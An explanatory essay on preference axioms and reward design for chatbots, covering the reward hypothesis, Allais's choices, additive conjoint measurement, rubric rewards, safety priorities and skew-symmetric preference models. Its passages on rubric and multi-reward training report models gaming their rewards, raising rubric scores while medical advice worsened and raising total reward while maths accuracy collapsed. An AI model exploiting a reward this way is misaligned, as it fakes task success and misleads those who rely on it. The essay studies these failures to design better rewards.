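Some systems receive rewards at several points, such as after each turn of a conversation. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions that preferences must satisfy for this to be true.

The four axioms, applied to whole histories, give each history a utility. One can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step *t* before two possible futures, *A* and *B*, must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step:

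*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*)[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two mixtures, so one can test it without knowing the utilities first. When all five axioms hold, the utility of *t* followed by a history *h* is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*). For given discount factors γ, only the unit of the reward is arbitrary. Adding 1 to the reward for every step could change the preferences, because it would favour longer conversations.

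A user who wants to hear a warning about withdrawal once but not twice violates the fifth axiom. At the start of a conversation, they prefer a reply with the warning to one without it, but after a first warning they prefer the reply without it. The difference in utility has changed sign, and no γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 can change its sign. The developer can fix this by letting the reward depend on a record of whether the chatbot has already given the warning.

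### A user who prefers a mixture

Suppose a user prefers a chatbot that gives Direct and Cautious half the time each to one that always gives Direct or always gives Cautious. An expected reward would have to make

½*r*(Direct) + ½*r*(Cautious)

larger than both *r*(Direct) and *r*(Cautious). This is impossible, because an average never exceeds its larger part.

The preference violates independence. If Direct is at least as good as Cautious, independence requires the same ranking after each is mixed half and half with Direct. The first mixture is just Direct, so Direct must be at least as good as the even mix of Direct and Cautious. If Cautious is the better response, the same argument shows that Cautious must be at least as good as the even mix.

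The closest a developer can come is to give both responses the same reward. Every mix of the two then earns the same average reward, so training does not push the model away from its original proportions. If the model started out giving Direct nine times as often as Cautious, it will continue to do so.

A developer can have this preference for practical reasons. Suppose a company wants its replies to be as plain as possible, provided that at least half contain a warning. The even mix is best, because always giving Direct breaks the rule and always giving Cautious satisfies it but is less plain than necessary. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example of a goal with a constraint on an average, and show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

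Experiments with gambles suggest that a preference for mixtures is common. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,102 people online for *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. In one set of questions, participants stated how large a prize would make a 30 per cent chance of winning it as good as a certain $9. They did the same for a gamble with a 3 per cent chance of the prize and a 90 per cent chance of $9. The second gamble is a mixture of the certain $9 and the first gamble, so expected utility theory predicts the same answer to both questions. For most of the 20 combinations of probabilities, participants on average accepted a smaller prize in the mixture. Someone who does this prefers the mixture to both of its parts when the prize is between their two answers. These results concern money, so they don't show how often people would want a mixture of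 chatbot responses.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

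Many people choose the certain million in choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in choice 2. No set of utilities allows both. If nothing has a utility of 0, choice 1 requires

*u*($1m) > 0.89*u*($1m) + 0.10*u*($5m), so 0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m),

while choice 2 requires 0.10*u*($5m) > 0.11*u*($1m). Within each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result, $1 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. Independence says that this shared part shouldn't affect the decision.

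How often people violate independence in this way depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It is more likely when payoffs are large and hypothetical. McGranaghan and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments by subtracting the share of people who took the safer option in choice 2 from the share who took it in choice 1. The difference averaged 17 percentage points in the 34 experiments that used Allais's probabilities, but −3 points in the other 47.

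Noise can also produce an apparent violation of independence. In a related test, people first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. They then choose again with both chances divided by four, to 25 and 20 per cent, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose someone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the safer option's expected utility is higher by 1 in the first choice. They will pick the safer option 73 per cent of the time in the first choice and 56 per cent in the second, even though their utilities satisfy independence.

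In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the option chosen more than half the time changes. Of 143 experiments of this kind, 41 per cent showed the expected violation and 7 per cent the reverse. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the expected violation in 78 per cent of them.

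The stricter test can still mislead when it pools people with different preferences, as McGranaghan and colleagues warn. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour the safer option by 3 units of utility and 40 per cent favour the riskier one by 6. Under the same formula, the safer option gets 57 per cent of the choices before the chances are divided by four and 48 per cent afterwards, even though nobody's utilities violate independence. A convincing test would have each person make both choices repeatedly.

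### What votes on single responses miss

Votes between single responses can't test independence, because the axiom concerns mixtures of responses. A user who wants variety and a user who doesn't could produce the same six win rates for the medicine responses.

Testing the axiom requires comparing policies. An annotator could compare three batches of replies to ten different users, one with ten Direct replies, one with ten Cautious replies and one with five of each. Consistently preferring the mixed batch to both of the others would violate independence. The instructions should ask which batch would serve the ten users best, since an annotator may prefer the mixed batch only because reading ten similar replies is tedious.

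Expected reward also does not capture some attitudes to rare disasters. Cutting the risk of a dangerous answer from 1 per cent to zero counts the same as cutting it from 11 to 10 per cent. A developer might value eliminating the risk more, as people who make Allais's choices appear to do.

A developer might even consider a disaster so bad that no improvement elsewhere could justify any added risk of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that this preference violates continuity but not independence, because no mixture containing the disaster is as good as a safe policy. Representing it takes two numbers for each policy: the probability of avoiding the disaster, which is compared first, and the expected reward, which only breaks ties. Adding any multiple of the first number to the second leaves the preferences unchanged, so rewards are comparable only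 between equally safe policies. In practice, two policies rarely have exactly the same estimated risk, so ordinary quality would hardly ever affect the ranking.

Expected reward can also fail to capture fairness between users. Suppose a service can refer only one of two equally urgent users to a pharmacist. Always referring the first user and always referring the second may be equally good, but tossing a coin may be fairer because it gives both a chance. If the two outcomes have the same reward, the coin toss has the same expected reward as either, so expected reward can't represent a preference for the coin toss.

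### Redescribing the outcome

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these examples describe the outcomes too coarsely. If the user wants variety across two conversations, the outcome should be the pair of replies. We can give a pair a utility of 1 if the replies differ and 0 if they are the same. A chatbot that tosses a coin each time has an expected utility of 0.5, while one that alternates between Direct and Cautious has 1. Under this description, the user's preferences satisfy independence and lead to a better policy than the even mix.

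The same reply works for Allais's choices if "nothing after turning down a certain million" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Suppose plain nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.3. The usual pair of choices is then consistent if the worse outcome is worth less than −2, because at −2 the gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.13 − 0.02 = 1, the same as the certain million. For fairness, the outcome would have to record whether the service chose the user by a fair draw.

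Redescription adds dimensions to what the reward model must represent. Four single replies need four scores, but ordered pairs of replies need 16, and sequences of ten need over a million. If only the previous reply matters, 16 scores are enough for conversations of any length, but the encoder has to represent both the previous reply and the current one. Annotators also have to judge pairs of replies, because the value of variety can't be inferred from votes on single replies. Bowling and colleagues likewise note that some goals that penalise variable rewards become representable once the system keeps a record of earlier results.

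Redescribing outcomes in enough detail makes independence impossible to violate. If each outcome's description includes everything else the policy might have produced, different policies never share an outcome, so the axiom no longer restricts preferences among them. The scores then can't predict how people would judge a new policy, because nobody has scored its outcomes. A developer should therefore add only specific features to the descriptions, such as the previous reply or the use of a fair draw, and then test independence again on mixtures of the redescribed outcomes.

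## Testing whether separate attributes add up

Developers often build a reward by combining separate judgments of a response. Some use a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria such as "mentions withdrawal effects" or "tells the user to contact the prescriber". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model judges each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted sum of its verdicts. Other reward models grade attributes such as detail, caution and tone on a scale, then add the grades.

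Scoring a response by adding up separate values for its attributes assumes more about preferences than giving it one overall score. It assumes, for instance, that extra caution is worth as much in a sparse answer as in a detailed one. The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives the conditions under which such assumptions hold. The economist Gerard Debreu published one version in 1960, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964.

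### Measuring one attribute against another

We can measure length by laying rods end to end, but we can't combine amounts of caution that way. In an abstract quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, Luce and Tukey say their axioms concern the effects of pairs "formed from two specified kinds of 'quantities'". We can then use changes in one attribute to measure changes in the other. If adding a warning exactly makes up for cutting an answer from 80 words to 50, the two changes affect the answer's value by the same amount in opposite directions.

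An additive score for detail and caution has the form

*v*(answer) = *d*(its detail) + *c*(its caution),

and one answer is at least as good as another exactly when its total is at least as high. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, set out the theorem. Preferences must be complete and transitive, each attribute must make a difference to some comparison, and four further conditions must hold:

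- Attribute independence: the ranking of two levels of detail is the same at every level of caution, and vice versa.
- Double cancellation: two preferences that share certain levels force a third (the next example shows how).
- Solvability: some available change in one attribute exactly offsets a change in the other. The theorem needs this only where one available level is too good for an exact match and another is not good enough.
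- The Archimedean axiom: equal steps along an attribute, however small, eventually pass any level of it.

Solvability is a structural axiom, and the other three are necessary. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation that involves only ties.

The uniqueness theorem allows us to replace *d* with α*d* + β₁ and *c* with α*c* + β₂, where α is positive. Each attribute has its own arbitrary zero, but the two share a unit. We can therefore say that a step in caution is worth twice a step in detail, but not that an answer gets more of its value from its detail than from its caution, because adding 100 to every detail score could reverse the comparison without changing any preference.

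### A table with no additive score

Suppose a developer writes nine answers to the medicine question, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of caution, and annotators rank them by majority preference from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | No caution | Some caution | Heavy caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low detail | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium detail | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High detail | 5 | 7 | 9 |

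The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so more detail and more caution are always better and attribute independence holds. But no additive score reproduces these ranks. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the scores for the three levels of detail, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ those for caution.

1. Low detail with some caution (rank 3) beats medium detail with none (rank 2), so *d*₁ + *c*₂ > *d*₂ + *c*₁.
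2. Medium detail with heavy caution (8) beats high detail with some (7), so *d*₂ + *c*₃ > *d*₃ + *c*₂.
3. Adding these gives *d*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₂ + *c*₃ > *d*₂ + *c*₁ + *d*₃ + *c*₂.
4. Both sides contain *d*₂ and *c*₂. Cancelling them leaves *d*₁ + *c*₃ > *d*₃ + *c*₁.
5. But high detail with no caution (5) beats low detail with heavy caution (4), so *d*₃ + *c*₁ > *d*₁ + *c*₃, which contradicts line 4.

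Double cancellation requires anyone who has the preferences in lines 1 and 2 to also have the preference in line 4. Bouyssou and Pirlot give almost the same example, but with the answers ranked 5 and 6 here swapped.

An additive model can still reproduce 35 of the 36 pairwise preferences, using scores of 0, 6 and 10 for detail and 0, 8 and 13 for caution. The only pair it gets wrong is high detail with no caution against low detail with heavy caution. A developer who saw 97 per cent accuracy would probably attribute the remaining error to noise, and might be right. To find out, the developer needs annotators to judge the three pairs in lines 1, 2 and 5 many times. If each true preference is two to one, about 83 votes per pair give an 80 per cent chance of confirming all three.

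Passing this test with a small table is weak evidence that preferences are additive, because 36 of the 42 strict rankings of a 3 by 3 table that rise along every row and column can be reproduced by adding a row score to a column score. A table with four levels of each attribute is a stricter test because all 16 of the 3 by 3 tables it contains have to pass.

### Independence with three or more attributes

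With two attributes, independence applies only to one attribute at a time. With three, it also applies to pairs, which is a much stronger condition. For example, the ranking of combinations of detail and tone must not depend on the level of caution. If at least three attributes matter and solvability holds, the theorem no longer needs double cancellation as a separate axiom.

For example, suppose the same nine answers all have a neutral tone, and that a warm tone would exactly make up for the difference between low and medium detail.

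1. Low detail with some caution beats medium detail with none. The latter is exactly as good as a warm answer with low detail and no caution. At low detail, then, some caution in a neutral tone beats no caution in a warm one. By independence, the same is true at high detail.
2. Medium detail with heavy caution beats high detail with some caution. The former is exactly as good as a warm answer with low detail and heavy caution, so this warm answer also beats high detail with some caution.
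3. By step 1, high detail with some caution beats a warm answer with high detail and no caution. Among warm answers, therefore, low detail with heavy caution beats high detail with none. By independence, the same must be true among neutral answers, but the table has the opposite preference.

A user with the preferences in the table must therefore violate independence once tone is included.

Checking each attribute separately would not reveal this kind of violation. Suppose a user values an answer at relevance × detail + warmth, where all three are positive. More of each attribute is always better, so each one passes its check. But at a relevance of 1, the user needs 2 extra units of detail to make up for losing 2 units of warmth, and at a relevance of 4 they need only half a unit. To see the difference, the developer has to vary detail and warmth together at several levels of relevance.

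### When more detail makes an answer worse

Some preferences fail even when attributes are tested one at a time, because whether more of an attribute is better depends on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A general answer about safety is acceptable, but precise instructions could help someone build a weapon. For a harmless request, such as how to wire a lamp, precise instructions are better.

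The reward can't give detail the same weight for every request, because that weight would have to be positive for the lamp and negative for the charge. Choosing different scores for the levels of detail doesn't help, because any additive score ranks the levels the same way for every request.

An interaction term can repair this. Let *x* be the detail of the answer and *g* the danger of the request, both between 0 and 1, and let the score be

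*x* − 3*xg* = *x*(1 − 3*g*).

More detail now raises the score when *g* is below one third and lowers it when *g* is above one third, because the term lets the multiplier on detail, 1 − 3*g*, change sign.

A product term doesn't repair every failure of additivity. If *a* and *b* are the values of two attributes, then

*a* + *b* + *kab* = [(1 + *ka*)(1 + *kb*) − 1] / *k*.

As long as both factors in the product are positive, taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so the ranking has an additive score and can't match the 3 by 3 table above. Adding a term for one specific combination can fix this. If the fitted score for high detail with no caution is increased by 3.5, it rises from 10 to 13.5, just above the 13 for low detail with heavy caution, and the scores then reproduce all 36 preferences. But a model with a separate term for every combination can fit any ranking, so a perfect fit would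 not be evidence for the model.

Polynomial conjoint measurement, which David Krantz and Amos Tversky developed in the late 1960s, covers rules between these extremes. For three attributes, the simple rules are *a* + *b* + *c*, (*a* + *b*)*c*, *ab* + *c* and *abc*, and versions that swap the attributes' roles. For instance, (detail + plainness) × relevance may be the right rule if detail and plainness are worth nothing in an irrelevant answer. Each rule has its own cancellation conditions, which a developer can test on people's preferences before training a model.

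Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain that when OpenAI trained GPT-5, the reward for safety-related prompts was helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. Dangerous instructions that score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earn nothing, while an overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6. In a controlled experiment, a model trained this way was safer than one trained to refuse on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on other requests. The two models also learned from different example answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

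When both scores are positive, helpfulness × safety ranks single answers exactly as log(helpfulness) + log(safety) does. The two rules can still rank chatbots differently, because reinforcement learning averages rewards. Suppose two chatbots always give perfectly safe answers, but the first has a helpfulness of 1 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while the second always has a helpfulness of 0.4. The average product is higher for the first (0.55 against 0.40), but the average sum of logarithms is higher for the second (−0.92 against −1.15). A test of additivity that uses only the order of single answers can't show which average to use.

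The usual statistical test for interactions depends on the scale too. Suppose the average ratings are 1 for a plain answer, 2 with extra detail, 2 with a warning and 4 with both. Detail adds 1 point without the warning and 2 with it, so a regression shows an interaction. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction disappears. A reversal like the one in the pyrotechnic example remains under any increasing rescaling.

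*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for interactions between attributes, on a fixed scale, in a survey where people chose between AI policy proposals with three attributes each. Proposals that combined safety objectives with government authority were slightly more popular than adding their separate effects would predict (*p* = 0.03), but the interactions were small compared with those effects. The survey covered policies rather than chatbot answers, and interactions that run in opposite directions for different people could cancel out in the pooled data.

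### How much of one attribute is worth the other

Suppose a user sees four answers, short or long, each with or without a warning. The user likes both length and warnings, and prefers the long answer without a warning to the short answer with one. An additive score must then give more points for the extra length than for the warning, but 1.01 times as many would reproduce the user's ranking just as well as 1,000 times as many.

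Suppose the short answer has 50 words and the long one has 200. The ratio is undetermined because solvability fails, meaning that no available length exactly matches the value of the warning. A standard sequence, a series of equal steps along one attribute, narrows the range of possible ratios.

| Answer with a warning | Equally good answer without one | Value of the longer answer, in warnings |
|---|---|---|
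| 50 words | 80 words | 1 |
| 80 words | 120 words | 2 |
| 120 words | 180 words | 3 |

If 180 words with a warning is better than 200 words without one, the extra length of the long answer is worth between 3 and 4 warnings. The developer can then write a briefer warning, chosen so that two steps with it go from 50 to 80 words. If 180 words with the brief warning is also better than 200 words without any, the extra length is worth between 3 and 3.5 full warnings. Smaller steps narrow the range further.

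Bouyssou and Pirlot describe three practical difficulties: people find exact ties harder to judge than preferences, many of the answers have to be written just for the test, and an error in one step carries over into all later ones. With votes, the developer has to find the length at which the win rate crosses 50 per cent, which requires many comparisons at each step.

Win rates alone don't measure how much length annotators would give up to get a warning. If annotators choose the longer answer by 4 to 1 and the answer with a warning by 2 to 1, Bradley-Terry gives score gaps of 1.39 and 0.69, but the ratio of 2 between these gaps reflects only how consistently people choose.

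Asking directly which attribute is more important doesn't solve the problem either. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this a common but critical mistake, because the answer depends on which levels are compared. Length may matter more than a warning when responses range from 50 to 200 words, but less when they range from 180 to 200. The objection is weaker for yes-or-no criteria, which have only two levels. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare the importance of rubric criteria in pairs, turned its answers into weights, and predicted preferences up to 5.79 per cent more accurately than with equal weights. This suggests that such judgements contain useful information, though they came from a model rather than from people's actual trade-offs.

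### Why finite data need so many tests

Solvability also makes a short list of axioms enough to guarantee an additive score. Without it, preferences can pass attribute independence and still have no additive score, and only a longer chain of comparisons shows why. Suppose a rubric has five yes-or-no criteria, A to E, and a user has these four preferences.

| Preferred response meets | Other response meets |
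|---|---|
| A | B, D |
| C, D | A, B |
| B, E | A, D |
| A, B, D | C, E |

Each column contains A, B and D twice and C and E once, so both columns have the same total whatever the weights. But every response on the left would need a higher score than the one beside it, which is impossible.

These preferences can still belong to a complete and transitive ranking of all 32 possible responses that satisfies independence for every group of criteria. One such ranking starts from weights of 3.9, 0.9, 2, 2.9 and 6 for A to E. These weights produce the preferences in the top three rows, but they rank C and E together (8.0) above A, B and D (7.7). No other combination falls between those two, so they can swap places without changing any other preference. Independence requires two responses to keep their order when both gain or lose the same criterion. These two have no criterion in common to lose,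 and together they use all five, so there is none that both could gain. Independence therefore doesn't restrict how they are ordered.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a counterexample of this kind in 1959, for rankings of events by probability. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a general condition. It applies to any *m* pairs of responses in which each level of each attribute appears equally often on the left and on the right, as in the columns of the table. If the left-hand response is at least as good in *m* − 1 of the pairs, it can't be strictly better in the remaining one. A finite set of responses has an additive score if and only if preferences are complete and satisfy this condition for every *m* of 2 or more.

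No fixed number of conditions on the list is enough for every set of preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that, for every *m*, some finite set of preferences satisfies the condition for *m* pairs and violates it for *m* + 1. For any particular set of responses, though, only finitely many conditions are needed, and a computer can test them all at once. Each level of each attribute becomes an unknown score, and each preference becomes an inequality. The 3 by 3 table gives six unknowns and 36 inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, either finds scores that fit or shows that none exist. If none exist, the developer can look for the smallest set of preferences whose reversal would allow a fit, and collect more votes on those pairs to see whether they were errors.

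Even when scores exist, they may not be unique. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, one attribute has three levels and another has two. The score of the middle level can be a third or two thirds of the way from the worst to the best without changing any preference. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite data fix the scores up to the choice of a shared unit and a separate zero for each attribute. Exact ties help because each one turns an inequality into an equation.

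### What a continuous latent space invents

A reward model seems to avoid these problems because it assigns a score to every point of a continuous space. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) cites a result by Peter Wakker that a complete, transitive and continuous preference over such a space satisfies restricted solvability. The model's scores therefore always allow an exact trade-off, even between responses that nobody has written or judged.

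These trade-offs may come entirely from the fitting procedure. For the short and long answers, one model might give length a weight of 1.1 and the warning a weight of 1, and another might give them 10 and 1. Both fit all of the user's preferences among the original four answers, so those preferences give no reason to choose one model over the other. But the models make opposite predictions about an answer with the warning and half of the extra length, as the models measure it. The first model scores this answer 1.55, above the 1.1 for the long answer without a warning. The second scores it 6, below the 10 for the long answer without a warning.

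Testing the axioms on the model's own scores is pointless, because a weighted sum satisfies independence and double cancellation whatever data it was fitted to. The developer has to test people's preferences instead, and collect new comparisons in the regions where the model fills in trade-offs. Some points in the space, such as one halfway between naming a medicine and not naming it, may not correspond to any possible response, and no comparison can test the scores there.

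### Strict priorities

Some people may refuse to trade one attribute for another. Suppose a user always prefers the safer of two answers and considers helpfulness only when the answers are equally safe. This preference is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. It satisfies attribute independence, since more of either attribute is always better when the other is held fixed.

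A preference that always puts safety before helpfulness violates the idea behind the Archimedean axiom, because no number of improvements in helpfulness adds up to one improvement in safety. It also violates solvability, because no change in helpfulness exactly offsets a change in safety. If both attributes vary continuously, no single score, additive or not, can represent this preference, for the order-density reason given earlier.

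With finitely many levels, a large weight can represent the priority. If safety is 0 or 1 and helpfulness is a whole number from 0 to 10, then

11 × safety + helpfulness

ranks every answer correctly. But the weight of 11 contains no information about how much helpfulness the user would give up for safety, because any larger number would work equally well. It also stops working if the scale is extended. On a scale from 0 to 20, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness of 20 would outscore a safe one with a helpfulness of 5.

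Averaging turns the strict priority back into a trade-off. Lowering the chance of a safe answer from 100 to 90 per cent reduces this score by 1.1 points on average, so an average gain of 2 points in helpfulness more than offsets the loss.

A veto has the same limitation. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by 0 if a response breaks any hard constraint, and by 1 otherwise. A response that breaks a constraint can then never outscore one that obeys them all, but a chatbot that sometimes breaks constraints can still have a higher average reward than one that never does. For example, a chatbot that breaks a constraint in 10 per cent of its responses and earns 0.70 on the rest averages 0.63, while one that always obeys the constraints might average 0.60. A veto also gives every violation a reward of 0, so it can't distinguish a mildly unsafe answer from a useless and very dangerous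 one.

### Tests of rubric rewards

The most direct recent test of additive rewards concerns medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Its score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

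The paper also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed it by about 1 point. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, mention something extra and score much higher. Physicians presumably don't value advice this way, because a reminder to drink water is useful alongside a correct decision about emergency care but doesn't make up for a wrong one. The reminder's value depends on another criterion, so attribute independence fails.

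To test whether adding up the criteria caused the loss, the paper kept their wording but grouped them, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 per cent, while shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing. A fuller method also rewrote each group as a single description and added conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care. This method scored 36.8, compared with 26.0 for adding up the criteria.

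So the sum caused part of the damage, but even the fuller method scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. Gaps in the criteria may explain some of the rest, since none of them penalised burying the main advice in a long answer. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so doctors might have scored the answers differently. The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and general dialogue, two judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the model trained on the sum to the untrained one.

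*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found much less effect from the method of combining criteria. When the criteria and the verdicts on them were held fixed, neither reweighting the criteria nor combining their scores in a hierarchy gave consistent improvements. The two papers may be compatible, because *From Structure to Validity* used rubrics to evaluate answers, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well. If few existing answers omit the main decision and make up the points on other criteria, a sum of the scores can rank those answers well and still be a poor training target.

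Sometimes a sum fails only because its weights are wrong. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, formatting and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer with the right format and length gets 2 points, while a correct one that misses both gets 1. Giving accuracy a weight of 3 would put every correct answer above every wrong one, so a weighted sum can produce this ranking. The researchers instead adjusted the weights during training to favour rewards that were lagging. Their method averaged 61 per cent accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 38 per cent for fixed weights, but scored lower on formatting and length.

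Predicting attributes alongside an overall preference doesn't show that the preference is their sum. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains an overall Bradley-Terry score and several attribute scores on the same features. It proves that, under certain conditions, the average attribute score has a lower bound that rises linearly with the overall score or, in some cases, stays constant. Because this is only a lower bound, two responses with the same attribute scores may still have different overall scores.

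The additive theorem gives all attributes a common unit, but a judge scoring responses for rubric rewards may use a different unit for each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge's score rises, on average, when a response really meets a criterion. For the judge Mistral-7B, this rise averaged 22.0 across criteria, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it, even when the rubric gives both the same weight.

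Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average rise made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. This is partly because stretching the scores of a criterion with a small rise also stretches their errors. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer met, which assumes that criteria add up and count equally. To test whether this is true of people's preferences, researchers need to ask people to choose between whole answers that meet different combinations of the criteria.

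## Choosing the number of dimensions when preferences cycle

Rubric totals and Bradley-Terry scores both give each response a single number, so neither can represent a preference cycle. A skew-symmetric embedding can represent one by turning each response into a vector and scoring responses in pairs, so that swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the score. The developer has to choose how many coordinates the vectors have. An embedding with too few can't represent some patterns of preference, but one with enough to fit any pattern can also fit patterns produced by noise.

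### How the embedding scores a pair

Take two coordinates first, and let *a* have the vector (*a*₁, *a*₂) and *b* the vector (*b*₁, *b*₂). An operator turns *a* through a right angle, to (−*a*₂, *a*₁). The score is the inner product of this turned vector with *b*, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

*s*(*a*,*b*) = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

In the model, this score is the log-odds that *a* beats *b*. The Bradley-Terry model is a two-dimensional embedding in which the first coordinate is a reward *r* and the second is 1 for every response, so the score is *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*).

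Letting both coordinates vary makes cycles possible. The score also equals the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle from *a* anticlockwise to *b*, so each response beats those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. For example, suppose Direct is at 0 degrees, Cautious at 120 and Referral at 240, each with a length of 0.895. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so each response beats the next with a score of 0.895² × 0.866 = 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1. These vectors reproduce the cycle exactly, whereas the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

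Larger embeddings group the coordinates in pairs. Each pair forms a plane with its own score, and these scores are added together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains such an embedding, the General Preference Model. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs the vector, and a separate component reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each plane. Comparing *K* responses takes only *K* vectors, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair, and its answer may depend on which response comes first.

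The General Preference Model also scales every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. In two dimensions, it can therefore only approximate Bradley-Terry, because the sines of two angles add up to roughly the sine of their sum only when the angles are small.

### Enough dimensions fit any table

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors of this kind can reproduce any finite table of scores in which swapping two responses reverses the sign. For *n* responses, the proof uses *n* planes. In the *j*th plane, response *i* has half its score against response *j* as its first coordinate, and its second coordinate is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The formula for comparing *i* with *j* then reduces to half of *s*(*i*,*j*) minus half of *s*(*j*,*i*), which equals *s*(*i*,*j*) because swapping the responses reverses the sign.

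This construction uses 2*n* dimensions, but *n* are always enough, and *n* − 1 are enough if *n* is odd. The smallest number that works is the rank of the table, which is even for tables of this kind. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) defines its model by this rank, which can be small even when the encoder describes each response with thousands of features.

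Two dimensions can therefore fit any three win rates among three responses, so a perfect fit to one triple is no evidence for the model. Four responses can reveal a failure. Two dimensions reproduce the scores of a set of responses exactly if and only if every four of them satisfy

*s*(*a*,*b*)*s*(*c*,*d*) − *s*(*a*,*c*)*s*(*b*,*d*) + *s*(*a*,*d*)*s*(*b*,*c*) = 0.

Bradley-Terry scores always satisfy this equation, but so do many scores that violate the product rule.

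### Fishburn's bilinear utility

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a measurement theory for such scores in 1982. His skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility assigns a number φ(*p*,*q*) to each pair of mixtures, and *p* is better than *q* exactly when φ(*p*,*q*) is positive. Swapping the mixtures reverses the sign, and the number is an average over independent draws from each:

φ(*p*,*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*′)φ(*y*,*y*′), summed over all pairs of responses.

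*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) proves that preferences have this form if they are continuous, convex and symmetric. Convexity implies, for instance, that a mixture of two options better than *p* is also better than *p*. Symmetry is a more technical condition about which mixtures are equally good. Preferences need not be transitive or satisfy mixture independence. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes that the theory reduces to expected utility when φ(*x*,*y*) = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*).

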